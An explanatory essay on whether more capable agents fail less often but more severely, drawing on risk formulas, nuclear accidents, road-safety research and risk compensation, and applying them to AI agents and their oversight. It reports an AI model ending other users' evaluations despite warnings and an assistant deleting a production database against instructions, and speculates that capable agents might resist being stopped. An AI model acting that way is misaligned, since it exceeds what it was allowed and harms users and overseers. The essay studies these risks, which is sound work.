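# Capability and the severity of failure: do more capable agents fail less often but do more damage?

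## Failure rate, severity and exposure: what the claim says

Skilled people and well-made machines usually fail less often than others. Whether they also do more damage when they fail, as a fast car does in a crash, is a long-standing question in road safety, aviation and finance. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because companies let AI systems act on computers with little supervision. The idea is hard to state exactly because people confuse at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

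A researcher at the AI company Anthropic asked an early version of the model Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation, a test running on a shared server, because it had stopped producing useful results. The model ended all users' similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists this among the model's reckless actions. If a weaker model made the same mistake but could only write out a command for the researcher to run, the researcher might notice that the command matched too many jobs, or the command might not work. Either way, the mistake would waste only a minute or two.

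Claude Mythos Preview was working as an AI agent, an AI model that acts through tools, such as a computer, over many steps with little human input. How much damage an agent's errors do depends partly on oversight, meaning human or automated checking that can notice and stop a system's actions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) contrast a coding assistant, whose suggestions a programmer approves before they take effect, with a customer-service agent, whose output takes effect directly. They also cite an assistant from the software company Replit that went against its instructions and deleted a production database, which holds the live data behind a working service.

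Alignment is the degree to which an AI system aims at what its developers and users intend. Greater capability should reduce mistakes caused by lack of skill, but it does not by itself correct a wrong aim, and a more capable agent can do more in pursuit of a wrong aim. Even a better-aligned model can pose a greater risk. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be both its best-aligned model and probably its greatest alignment-related risk.

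### Expected harm

Capability means the range and difficulty of the things a person, machine or AI system can do when it tries. A failure is an outcome that the people responsible for the system did not want, whether it came from lack of skill or from a wrong aim. The failure rate, p, is the share of tasks, trips or actions that end in failure. Severity is the harm that a failure does, given that one has happened, and s is its average. Exposure covers how many tasks people give the system, N, and how dangerous the settings of those tasks are. Expected harm is the product:

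H = N × p × s

Road-safety researchers use much the same division. *Traffic safety*, by Connected Automated Driving, attributes the number of deaths and injuries to exposure, risk and consequence.

The average s covers failures only, but some published severity scores also include tasks on which the model did not fail. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 375 harmful tasks, many of them disguised as innocent work, and scored severity as the share of harmful steps that a model carried out. The small model Qwen3-32B scored 0.79 and the much larger Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 0.24. These scores appear to average over refused tasks as well, and the small model refused 16% of the tasks while the large one refused 74%. Dividing each score by the share of tasks that the model did not refuse gives about 0.94 for both. If the scores do include refused tasks,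 the large model failed far less often than the small one, but its failures were just as severe.

A change in the mix of tasks can also look like a change in severity. Suppose a weak agent is given 10,000 routine tasks and fails on 0.5% of them, and each failure does 1 unit of harm. Expected harm is 50. A stronger agent fails on only 0.1% of routine tasks, so its owners trust it with 1,000 hard tasks as well as 9,000 routine ones. It fails on 1% of the hard tasks, and each of those failures does 20 units of harm. Expected harm is now 9 + 200 = 209. The overall failure rate has dropped from 0.5% to 0.19%, and average severity has risen elevenfold. A failure on a routine task is no worse than before, so the whole rise in severity comes from the hard tasks the owners chose to hand over. Because N counts only the number of tasks, the danger of their settings affects the formula through p and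 s.

### Four claims in one

"More capable systems do more damage" can mean any of these:

1. Capability raises the worst possible harm. A stronger system could, in its worst failure, do more than a weaker one ever could.
2. Capability raises average severity. The typical cost per failure, s, goes up.
3. Capability raises total expected harm. H goes up, even after counting the failures that no longer happen.
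4. Capability concentrates harm. A larger share of the total comes from rare, large events.

The invented systems below show that the four quantities do not always rise and fall together. In the last column, a failure counts as large if its harm is 10 or more.

| System | Tasks | Failures | Worst harm | Average severity | Expected harm | Share from large failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 10,000 | 100 of harm 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0% |
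| Mostly trivial failures | 10,000 | 99 of harm 0.1, one of 50 | 50 | 0.6 | 60 | 83% |
| Fewer, worse failures | 10,000 | 10 of harm 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 0% |
| Ten times the work | 100,000 | 100 of harm 3 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 0% |
| One disaster | 10,000 | 9 of harm 0.5, one of 45.5 | 45.5 | 5 | 50 | 91% |

The system with mostly trivial failures has a worst case fifty times as severe as the weak system's, but its average failure is milder. The system with fewer, worse failures has five times the weak system's average severity but does half the total harm. The system that does ten times the work does three times the total harm, without any single large failure. The "one disaster" system does half the weak system's total harm, nearly all of it in one failure.

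"Fewer, worse failures" and "one disaster" have the same N, p and s, so the formula cannot distinguish them, though an organisation that could absorb ten losses of 5 might not survive one loss of 45.5. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) likewise thought the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They proposed a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. Rabanser and colleagues nonetheless attribute the product to them and use it in their safety score, which is one minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. They exclude that score from their overall reliability average because an agent can behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

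Nuclear power is a real example of concentration. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014. Accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent per operating reactor from the 1970s onwards, and their median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the largest accidents grew larger relative to the rest, and Fukushima in 2011 accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in the record. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drop in the median may reflect fuller reporting of small accidents after Three Mile Island in 1979. Fuller reporting cannot explain Fukushima, but a pattern that depends so heavily on one accident is weak evidence of a trend.

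### The break-even condition

Write H₁ = N₁ × p₁ × s₁ for a weaker system and H₂ = N₂ × p₂ × s₂ for a stronger one. Dividing the second by the first shows that the stronger system does more total harm only if

(N₂/N₁) × (p₂/p₁) × (s₂/s₁) > 1

If a weak system fails on 1% of 10,000 tasks and each failure does 1 unit of harm, its expected harm is 100 units. A stronger system fails on 0.1% of the same tasks. If each of its failures does 5 units of harm, its expected harm is 50 units and it is the safer system. If each does 30 units, its expected harm is 300 units and the weaker system is safer. The two are equally harmful when each of the stronger system's failures does 10 units of harm, because it fails a tenth as often.

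That threshold depends on the number of tasks. If the owners respond to the better record by giving the stronger system three times as much work, its total harm equals the weak system's at a severity of 3.3, and the version with a harm of 5 per failure does more total harm than the weak system (150 against 100). With ten times as much work, any rise in severity makes the stronger system more harmful in total. So neither a falling failure rate nor a rising severity is enough to show whether a system has become safer. That requires the ratios between the two systems for failure rate, severity and number of tasks. Because the condition uses only ratios, severity can be measured in dollars, deaths or hours of lost work, provided the unit is the same for both systems.

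A change in p need not change s in either direction. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), an earlier analysis of nuclear incidents, concluded that better procedures and technology had been quite successful at preventing incidents, but that containment of the remaining incidents had not significantly improved. With s roughly constant, any reduction in p is an improvement.

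### Why tests miss rare, severe failures

If a system's true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. After 100 operations without complications, a surgeon can rule out only a complication rate above 3% with 95% confidence.

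The gap is much larger for a system in wide use. A system that passes a thousand tests without failing could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures over ten million tasks.

Self-driving cars show how much evidence it takes to bound the rate of rare, severe failures. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, which again follows from the 3/n rule. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, the RAND study, concluded that test-driving alone could not supply enough evidence on deaths and injuries. By March 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven about 220 million miles with no human driver. Even if no one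 had died over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would still be about 1.4 per 100 million miles. Serious injuries are common enough to measure much sooner, and Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. So there can be good evidence that a system is safer in ordinary accidents but very little evidence about its worst ones.

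The same problem arises with language models at a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. They estimated the probability that each test query would produce an unwanted answer, then extrapolated from the highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a related method to predict risk across a set of 7,725 queries from 30% of them, also with good results. These methods improve estimates of how likely a bad answer is, but they don't measure how much harm it would do.

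Severity is harder to estimate than the failure rate, and it becomes harder still as the failure rate falls, because there are fewer failures to study. A system that fails on 0.1% of 10,000 test tasks produces ten failures. If one failure in a hundred is disastrous, there is about a 90% chance that none of those ten is.

The difficulty grows when losses follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In the standard example, the Pareto distribution, the probability that a loss exceeds x is (L/x)^α for any x above a minimum loss L, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The mean is αL/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. Taleb, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), notes that in some "80/20" distributions, 92% of observations fall below the true mean. A typical short record therefore lacks the few huge losses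 that make up much of the mean, and its average is too low. Taleb calculates that an average needs about 10¹¹ observations from an 80/20 distribution to become as stable as it would be after 30 from a normal distribution.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, estimated the error for war. They studied 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and fitted a curve to the largest, with the world's population as the upper limit on casualties. They inferred a mean casualty count at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars. Casualty figures for ancient wars are often guesses, but the estimate of the tail changed little when they varied the figures or dropped part of the data.

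Wheatley and colleagues estimated α at about 0.55 for nuclear accidents since 1980. Taken literally, that value makes the mean infinite, so the average of past accidents never converges, however long the record. Real damage has a ceiling, so the true mean is finite, but it depends mostly on how bad the largest possible accident is. No one knows whether losses from AI agents have such a heavy tail. If they do, the s in the break-even condition will have to come from an analysis of what an agent could do with its access, because the average of its past failures will usually be too low.

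## The sports-car analogy, part by part

People often compare a clever person or a capable machine to a fast car to argue that failures become more severe as capability rises. A sports car hits harder than a slower car, needs better brakes, and does more damage in the hands of a poor driver. The comparison has no known inventor, and the people who use it draw different lessons from it.

Edward de Bono (1982), in *De Bono's Thinking Course*, likened intelligence to a car's horsepower and thinking to the skill of its driver. The owner of a powerful car who does not learn to drive well wastes the power and may endanger others, while the owner of a weak car can make up for it with skill. De Bono gave the danger only one sentence. He worried more that clever people defend a view so well that they stop looking for a better one. He once asked 70 bright young adults to write about making marriage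 a renewable five-year contract, and 67 gave their opinion in the first sentence and spent the rest of the essay supporting it. De Bono (1985) used the car again to argue that clever people also need lessons in thinking, since engineering determines a car's potential but people must learn to drive.

The science journalist David Robson made danger the main point of the analogy in his book *The Intelligence Trap* (2019). Dahunsi's *The Intelligence Trap Book* reproduces the passage, which warns that a car without brakes, steering or a good map may end up in oncoming traffic, and that "the faster the engine, the more dangerous you are". Krockow (2019), in *Don’t be the Ferrari going around in circles*, asks Robson's readers whether they are a Ferrari going round in circles or a Porsche headed for a cliff. The Ferrari only wastes its power. The Porsche is an odd example, because a slow car that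 goes over the same cliff is wrecked just as badly. The bigger engine only gets the car there sooner, which leaves less time for anyone to stop it.

strategy+business' *Smart and dumber*, another review of Robson's book, quotes the historian Charles R. Morris on the 2008 financial crisis: "only the very smartest people can make truly catastrophic mistakes". The reviewer suspects Morris of exaggerating. Anyone can blunder badly, but clever people more often rise to positions where a blunder costs a lot. In terms of the analogy, that is a point about the road and not the engine.

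In discussions of AI the analogy is mostly about brakes, but people mean different things by them. Kevin Andrews, a technology blogger, told the Canadian radio station VOCM that anyone who keeps building faster race cars has to spend as much time on the brakes as on the engine. He was worried about whether people would use powerful AI responsibly. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, "building the brakes" means giving humanity the option to hold back AI development if safety requires it. *AI needs a brake pedal before the next model jump*, an article for software developers, applies the idea to a single product. It advises developers to ask what would happen if the model inside became twice as capable next week. If the product might then take more actions than they intended, or spend too much money, it has no brake pedal yet.

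### Energy and brakes

That a fast car crashes harder is simple physics. A car of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy

E = ½mv²

so a car at 100 km/h carries four times the energy it carries at 50 km/h. To stop the car, the brakes have to remove all of it. If they slow the car at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is d = v²/2a, which is also four times as long from 100 km/h as from 50. Suppose the brakes can only just stop a car from 50 km/h before it reaches an obstacle. Over the same distance, they take the same amount of energy out of a car that starts at 100 km/h. That is only a quarter of what it has, so it hits the obstacle at √(100² − 50²), or about 87 km/h.

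The same formula is relevant to Andrews's advice. If engineers double both a car's speed and the strength of its brakes, the car needs twice the distance to stop. Keeping the distance the same requires brakes four times as strong. There is no known equivalent of this rule for AI agents, so putting as much effort into the brakes as into the engine could be far too little or more than enough.

At 50 km/h, a sports car carries no more kinetic energy than a family car of the same weight, even though its top speed is higher. A more powerful engine makes the worst possible crash more severe because it allows higher speeds, but it raises average severity only if drivers drive faster.

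Good brakes can lead drivers to go faster. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter remarked that cars travel faster than they otherwise would because they have brakes. He was defending patents, long-term contracts and even some price agreements between firms. He argued that firms need such protection to risk large investments in a fast-changing economy, even though at any single moment it seems only to hold back output. He did not think every restriction worked this way, and he acknowledged that cartels throughout an economy might sabotage all progress.

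Schumpeter's point was about speed, but it could also apply to danger. By the formula, a driver with brakes twice as strong can go about 41% faster (√2 times the speed) and still stop in the same distance, but the car then carries twice the energy. That makes no difference as long as the driver sees the obstacle in time and the brakes work. If the driver is asleep or the brakes fail, the car crashes with twice the energy it would have had at the old speed. A driver who speeds up by less than 41% can stop in a shorter distance than before, but still hits harder if the car never brakes.

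### How speed changes the number of crashes and the harm they do

Energy alone does not predict deaths, because speed also affects whether a crash happens at all. Traffic researchers capture both effects with the power model. If the mean speed of traffic changes from V₀ to V₁, the model predicts that the number of crashes changes from Y₀ to

Y₁ = Y₀ × (V₁/V₀)^k

where the exponent k is larger for more serious crashes. Nilsson, a researcher at Lund in Sweden, argued from the laws of physics that k should be 2 for all crashes with injuries, 3 for crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 4 for fatal crashes. His 2004 thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, tested the model and found it valid for injury crashes and fatal crashes. For small changes the exponents give a rule of thumb, which appears in Global Road Safety Facility's *Speed Management Tool*: 1% more speed means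 about 2% more injury crashes, 3% more severe crashes and 4% more fatal ones. Deaths rise a little faster than fatal crashes, because the number of people who die in each fatal crash also goes up.

*A re-parameterisation of the Power Model* (Elvik, 2013) gives exponents that Elvik had estimated in 2009 from 115 studies. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) uses only newer studies in which the authorities had changed a speed limit or its enforcement. The road layout stays the same in such cases, so most of the change in crashes should come from the change in speed.

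| Outcome | Nilsson | Elvik, all roads | Rural roads and motorways | Urban and residential roads | Elvik and colleagues, newer studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | between 4 and 8 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Fatal crashes | 4 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | – |
| Serious-injury crashes | 3 (including fatal ones) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | – |
| All injury crashes | 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Damage to property only | – | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | – |

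The exponents are lower in towns than on rural roads, which suggests that a given percentage change in speed has a larger effect on crashes when traffic is already fast. But a power model with a single exponent predicts the same percentage drop in fatal crashes when traffic slows from 100 to 75 km/h as when it slows from 20 to 15, though very few crashes at 20 km/h kill anyone. Elvik therefore also fitted an exponential curve, Y₁ = Y₀ × e^(β(V₁ − V₀)), in which the effect depends on the difference in km/h. With his β of 0.069 for fatal crashes, slowing from 100 to 75 km/h prevents 82% of them, compared with 29% for slowing from 20 to 15. He preferred the exponential curve overall, though the two models fit fatal crashes about equally well.

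Comparing the exponents for deaths and for injury crashes roughly separates frequency from severity. For a 10% rise in speed, Elvik's figures for all roads imply 15% more injury crashes and 31% more deaths per injury crash. The newer figures imply 45% more injury crashes and 16% more deaths per injury crash. Most of the added harm therefore comes from worse crashes in the older figures and from more crashes in the newer ones. The newer figures rest on only 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes, and a simpler weighted average of those estimates gave exponents of 4.4 for deaths and 2.4 for injury crashes, closer to the older values. Some of the rise in injury crashes also reflects greater severity, since a faster crash injures people whom a slower one would have left unhurt. The split is uncertain, but frequency and severity both rise with speed in all these estimates.

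This fits the analogy poorly. The claim is that more capable agents fail less often but do more damage each time, whereas faster traffic crashes more often and does more damage per crash. Speed measures how hard someone pushes a car, which is a poor guide to how good the car is.

Elvik and colleagues also suggest why speed might matter more than it used to. A car with old equipment may be unable to avoid an accident at either 50 or 55 km/h, while one with emergency brake assistance might just stop in time from 50 but not from 55. (Ignoring the driver's reaction time, the stopping formula implies that a car that could only just stop from 50 km/h would hit the obstacle at 23 km/h if it started from 55.) In Norway, the share of car travel with this equipment rose from zero in 1996 to 79% in 2018. On streets with traffic at around 55 km/h, estimates of the exponent rose from about 1.5 in British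 studies of 2004 and 2005 to 6.5 in an Australian study of 2007 and 10.3 in a Canadian one of 2015. Elvik and colleagues warn against reading too much into so few studies. If they are right, better safety equipment prevents many crashes but also makes the driver's choice of speed matter more.

### Death rates of real cars

Studies of speed limits compare roughly the same cars and drivers at different speeds. Testing whether powerful cars do more harm in practice requires comparing different models, whose drivers also differ.

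The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, has calculated driver death rates by model about every three years since 1989. The newest figures, in *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026), cover deaths from 2021 to 2024 in 2023 models and in earlier versions with the same design. IIHS counts deaths per million registered vehicle years, where a vehicle year is one vehicle registered for one year. It gives one rate for a model's own drivers and another for the drivers of vehicles it collided with.

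| Class | Own drivers killed | Other drivers killed |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 37 | 53 |
| Minicars | 158 | 55 |
| Small cars | 79 | 56 |
| Midsize sports cars | 73 | 41 |
| Large sports cars | 75 | 61 |
| Large cars | 104 | 107 |
| Midsize wagons | 27 | 27 |
| Large luxury cars | 26 | 50 |
| Large luxury SUVs | 10 | 26 |
| Very large pickups | 24 | 110 |

Drivers die in sports cars about twice as often as in the average vehicle, and in minicars about twice as often as in sports cars. The Kia Rio, a cheap minicar, has the highest driver death rate of any model, at 170. The Chevrolet Camaro and Corvette, both sports cars, are at 88 and 82. Sports cars as a class are not especially deadly to others either. The rate for midsize sports cars is below the average for all vehicles, and the rate for large ones is close to that for minicars.

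Muscle cars, some of which IIHS classes as large cars, have the highest rates among powerful cars. The ordinary Dodge Charger has a rate of 90 for its own drivers and 136 for others. Both rates are higher for the HEMI version, which has a larger engine, at 127 and 161. This is about the closest the figures come to a comparison in which only the engine differs, but people who pay extra for a bigger engine may also drive faster. IIHS's president, David Harkey, says of sports cars and muscle cars that "they're dangerous mainly because of how they're driven".

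Earlier figures look similar. IIHS's *Latest driver death rates highlight dangers of muscle cars* (2023) counted six muscle cars and eight small cars or minicars among the 21 models with the highest driver death rates. According to IIHS's *Driver death rates by make and model*, a minicar had the highest rate in each round from 2011 to 2020 models. A sports car, the Nissan 350Z, had the highest rate among 2008 models, at 143.

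Weight explains much of the rest. When two vehicles collide head-on and lock together, each vehicle's change in velocity is proportional to the other's mass. If a three-tonne pickup and a one-tonne car meet at 50 km/h each, the car's velocity changes by 75 km/h and the pickup's by only 25. Very large pickups accordingly have one of the lower death rates for their own drivers and the highest of any class for other drivers. The Ram 3500, a heavy-duty pickup, has the highest rate of any model for other drivers, at 204. Counting only deaths inside the vehicle would rank these pickups among the safer choices.

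Adding the two rates gives a rough total of 213 for minicars, 211 for large cars, 136 for large sports cars, 134 for very large pickups and 36 for large luxury SUVs. The last group includes the Porsche Cayenne, a fast, heavy vehicle whose four-wheel-drive version has rates of only 7 and 15. So the least powerful cars have the highest total by a small margin, and some very powerful ones have among the lowest. The totals leave out passengers, cyclists and pedestrians.

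Death rates per vehicle year do not measure severity, because they combine three factors in the formula for expected harm: how much people drive a model (N), how often it crashes (p) and how many drivers die per crash (s). Testing whether powerful cars crash harder would require data on deaths per crash for comparable crashes.

IIHS adjusts driver death rates only for the age and sex of drivers, not for how fast or how far they drive. Its *Procedure for calculating driver death rates by vehicle make and series* (2026) multiplies the raw rate for a model's own drivers by (1 + 1.48P)/1.30, where P is the share of the model's dead drivers who were women aged 25 to 64. This lowers the rate by 23% if P is 0 and raises it by about a third if P is 0.5. IIHS thinks that new or inexperienced drivers may be more likely to choose cheap cars, and that people who work double shifts or several jobs may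 drive more miles a day than richer people. It also attributes the gap between sports cars, ordinary cars and wagons mostly to differences in driving.

A model's death rate can vary widely for reasons that have little to do with the car. The Volkswagen Atlas, a midsize SUV, has an other-driver death rate of 94 with two-wheel drive and 13 with four-wheel drive, and the extra driven wheels can hardly explain a sevenfold difference. Different roads and drivers may account for some of it. Chance may too, since IIHS includes models with as few as 100,000 vehicle years, for which a single death adds about 10 to the rate. Six models had no driver deaths, but by the 3/n rule a model with no deaths in 100,000 vehicle years could still have a true rate of up to 30, not far below the average of 37. The rates for whole classes are more reliable because they are based on far more deaths, though the drivers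 still differ from class to class.

### From the car to an AI agent

Each part of the car has a rough counterpart in an AI agent.

| Car | AI agent | Effect on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | How much the agent can do, and how fast | Raises the worst possible harm |
| Brakes | Human approval, automated monitors, spending limits, a way to stop the agent | Lower the failure rate and severity, if they act in time |
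| Driver | The user, who sets the task, and the model, which chooses the steps | Affects the failure rate and how much of its ability the agent uses |
| Road | The systems the agent can reach, and what depends on them | Largely decides what a given error costs |

The road, which stands for the systems an agent can access, affects the severity of failure more for an agent than for a car. A car at 100 km/h carries the same energy on any road, but the harm from an agent's command to delete a database depends on which database it is. The command may do no harm if the database is a test copy, lose an hour's work if there is a recent backup, and destroy a company's records if there is none. A weak agent with access to the live system can therefore do more damage than a strong one without it, and people can limit severity by limiting access, whatever the agent's capability.

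A speed limit also restricts how much of an engine's power can be used. In *How much intelligence do you really need?*, Bachman compares AI models to a golf cart, a Toyota Camry, a Ferrari and a Formula 1 car. He argues that most people will gain little from the fastest, because a car that can do 300 mph won't get them to the grocery store sooner. He was writing about value for money, but the point also applies to harm. An agent that only does tasks well within its ability has no use for its extra capability, and should simply make fewer mistakes.

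The analogy works less well for brakes. A mechanic can fit a bigger engine in a car without touching the brakes. In an agent, the same model writes the command that stops a batch of jobs and checks whose jobs they are, and training will often improve both abilities together. Noticing a hazard, slowing down and asking before an irreversible step are capabilities too. A more capable agent may therefore fail less often and also catch more of its errors while they are still small, which would lower severity. But an agent may not use these abilities. Claude Mythos Preview ended other users' evaluations despite specific warnings to be careful. External brakes, such as an approval step, do not improve just because the model does.

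A car also does not choose where to go. When de Bono and Robson apply the image to people, the engine and the driver are in the same person, but they are at least partly separate. According to strategy+business, measures of "decision-making competence" that predict bankruptcy and divorce are only slightly related to measures of intelligence. An agent's user names the destination, but the agent chooses the route and may head somewhere else if it has a wrong aim. Better steering and better hazard detection would then help it get there. Greater capability might also help an agent resist being stopped, if it were inclined to, whereas a bigger engine does not help a car keep people away from the brake pedal.

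## Skilled people: harder tasks and greater confidence

Skilled people can choose how to use their skill. Leonard Evans's *Driver Behavior* (1991) separates a driver's performance, what the driver can do, from behaviour, what the driver actually does. Ordinary driving is "self-paced", meaning that drivers set the difficulty of their task by choosing their speed, their distance from the car in front and when to overtake. Drivers who become more skilled can keep the task the same and crash less, or they can make it harder. A commenter on the blog post *Humans can drive cars* suggests that people seem barely competent enough to drive because they drive as fast as they can, and that more competent people would drive faster.

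Skill mostly reduces crashes when someone else sets the pace, as with bus and tram drivers, who follow fixed routes and timetables. Evans cites a study of Helsinki's bus and tram drivers from 1947 to 1973, in which crash rates were strongly correlated with scores on performance tests. Bus drivers in Calgary who did better on laboratory tests of information processing also crashed less. A British study found a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

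Others also give skilled people harder work. Hospitals send difficult operations to their best surgeons, and Anthropic notes that experienced mountain guides lead harder climbs than novices do. A skilled person's record can then look worse than a novice's, even if the skilled person would do every task more safely.

### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risks because skill or equipment makes one safer, or makes one feel safer. The psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks described the idea in 1938, before it had this name. They argued that better brakes do not make driving safer, because drivers soon learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), another chapter of Evans's book, presents this argument alongside a 1949 reply by Smeed, who agreed that drivers tend to react this way but saw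 no reason why the reaction should exactly cancel the benefit.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that riskier driving had cancelled the benefit of car safety rules. From the mid-1960s, American regulators had required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman used trends from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths. His figures over time suggested that the devices had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. If so, drivers had shifted some of the danger from themselves to others.

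The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further, proposing in his theory of risk homeostasis that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. A safety measure would then have no lasting effect on accidents unless it changed how much risk people were willing to accept. Wilde pointed out that American road deaths per head showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, although deaths per kilometre fell by a factor of about nine.

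Those two figures imply that Americans drove about nine times as far per head in 1987 as in 1927. Higher incomes and longer commutes could explain that increase without any target level of risk. Critics also note that deaths per head fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987, and that individual drivers cannot find out the national death rate and correct for it.

Evans put the possible outcomes into one formula. If engineers expect a change to improve safety by ΔS_eng when nobody changes their behaviour, the actual improvement is

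ΔS_act = (1 + f) × ΔS_eng

where f measures how people respond. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road-safety research centre, asks whether an airbag that cuts injury risk by 25% in any given accident would cut deaths by 25%. With f = −0.4, the benefit would be 15%. With f = −1 there would be none, and with any lower value the airbag would do harm.

| Value of f | Result | Evans's examples |
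|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Safer than engineers expected | Possibly the American 55 mph speed limit of 1974 |
| About 0 | As safe as expected | Protective beams inside car doors, seat-belt laws |
| Between −1 and 0 | Safer, but by less than expected | Studded tyres, faster acceleration, anti-lock brakes |
| About −1 | No change | Compulsory vehicle inspection, driver education |
| Below −1 | More dangerous than before | Painted pedestrian crossings |

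Evans placed most of these examples by judgement, because the data were too poor to calculate f. He also disliked the term "risk compensation", since it implies a motive when researchers have observed only a change in behaviour.

One experiment on engine power gives a value for f. Evans and Herman asked drivers in a stationary car to decide when it was too late to pull out in front of an oncoming one. The experimenters could set the stationary car to accelerate normally or sluggishly. Normal acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they responded by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. This used up 74% of the extra margin, so f was about −0.74.

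The clearest case of a perverse effect involved pedestrians. Herms counted accidents over five years at 400 painted crossings and 400 unpainted ones. Relative to the number of people crossing, drivers hit about twice as many on the painted crossings, perhaps because the paint made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. The accidents were about equally severe, with about 10% of the pedestrians hit dying on both kinds of crossing (18 of 177 on painted ones and 3 of 31 on unpainted ones).

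### Racing drivers and skid courses

The best-known study of highly skilled drivers is *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers* (Williams and O'Neill, 1974). In the early 1970s, American officials were considering a Master Driver's License, which would have given extra privileges to drivers of proven skill. Williams and O'Neill identified people in Florida, New York and Texas who held national competition licences from the Sports Car Club of America, and compared their official records on public roads with those of other drivers of the same age and sex.

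*Association between driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and crashes*, a review of the evidence by Heesch and Ng (2017), describes a sample of 447 racing drivers and 1,053 others. The racing drivers had more crashes per head and far more speeding offences in all three states, though the crash gap in Texas could have been due to chance. They did worse in all 12 of the comparisons that Evans counts across the states and types of record.

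This does not prove that skill made them more dangerous. Racing drivers probably drove more miles, and although the mileage figures from New York did not explain the gap, those figures were sparse. People who like speed may take up racing, and they might have crashed more without their extra skill. Heesch and Ng also point out that most of the offences happened before 1971, the date of the list that identified the racing drivers, so some of them may not yet have started racing. The study also counted crashes without measuring how severe they were.

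A much larger survey, Heesch and Ng's (2017) *Associations between advanced driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and collisions*, found little difference. It compared 3,050 Australians who took part in motor sport with two control groups. Of the motor sport participants, 17% had been in a collision as a driver in the past five years. Those who drove less than 10,000 km a year, or at least 20,000 km, were no more or less likely than the control groups to have had a collision. Those in between had more collisions than one control group but not the other. The answers were self-reported and motor sport bodies helped commission the work, so the survey is not strong evidence that racing drivers are safe, but it suggests that mileage explains part of the older result. Neither study found what supporters of the Master Driver's License had assumed, that racing skill makes people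 safer on the road.

Skid courses are a better test of the effect of skill, because some countries have made everyone take them. *Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) measured the effect of two courses in the second phase of Norwegian driver training. The course on driving in the dark reduced accident risk for a couple of years afterwards, and the course on slippery roads increased it. Both effects appeared only among men. Teaching the same topics in the first phase had no effect.

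*How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, reports that compulsory skid courses in Norway, Sweden and Finland had either no effect or a bad one. It attributes this to the courses raising confidence more than skill, since they are too short to make the right reactions automatic but drivers leave thinking they have mastered them. The dark-driving course may have helped because it mainly taught people how little they could see, although Glad's result does not establish that.

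A later Norwegian course took account of attitudes by sorting drivers into types such as sensation seekers and safety seekers. Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) tested it on 169 students and found no significant effect on accidents or on confidence. With so few students, even a large change in accident risk would be hard to detect.

Backcountry skiers can similarly use avalanche training either to avoid dangerous slopes or to ski slopes they would once have avoided. Ian McCammon, an avalanche researcher, reviewed 715 recreational avalanche accidents in the United States between 1972 and 2003. For each accident, he counted the well-known warning signs present, such as recent avalanches or heavy new snow. In terrain they knew well, parties with advanced training exposed themselves to about as much danger as parties with little or no training.

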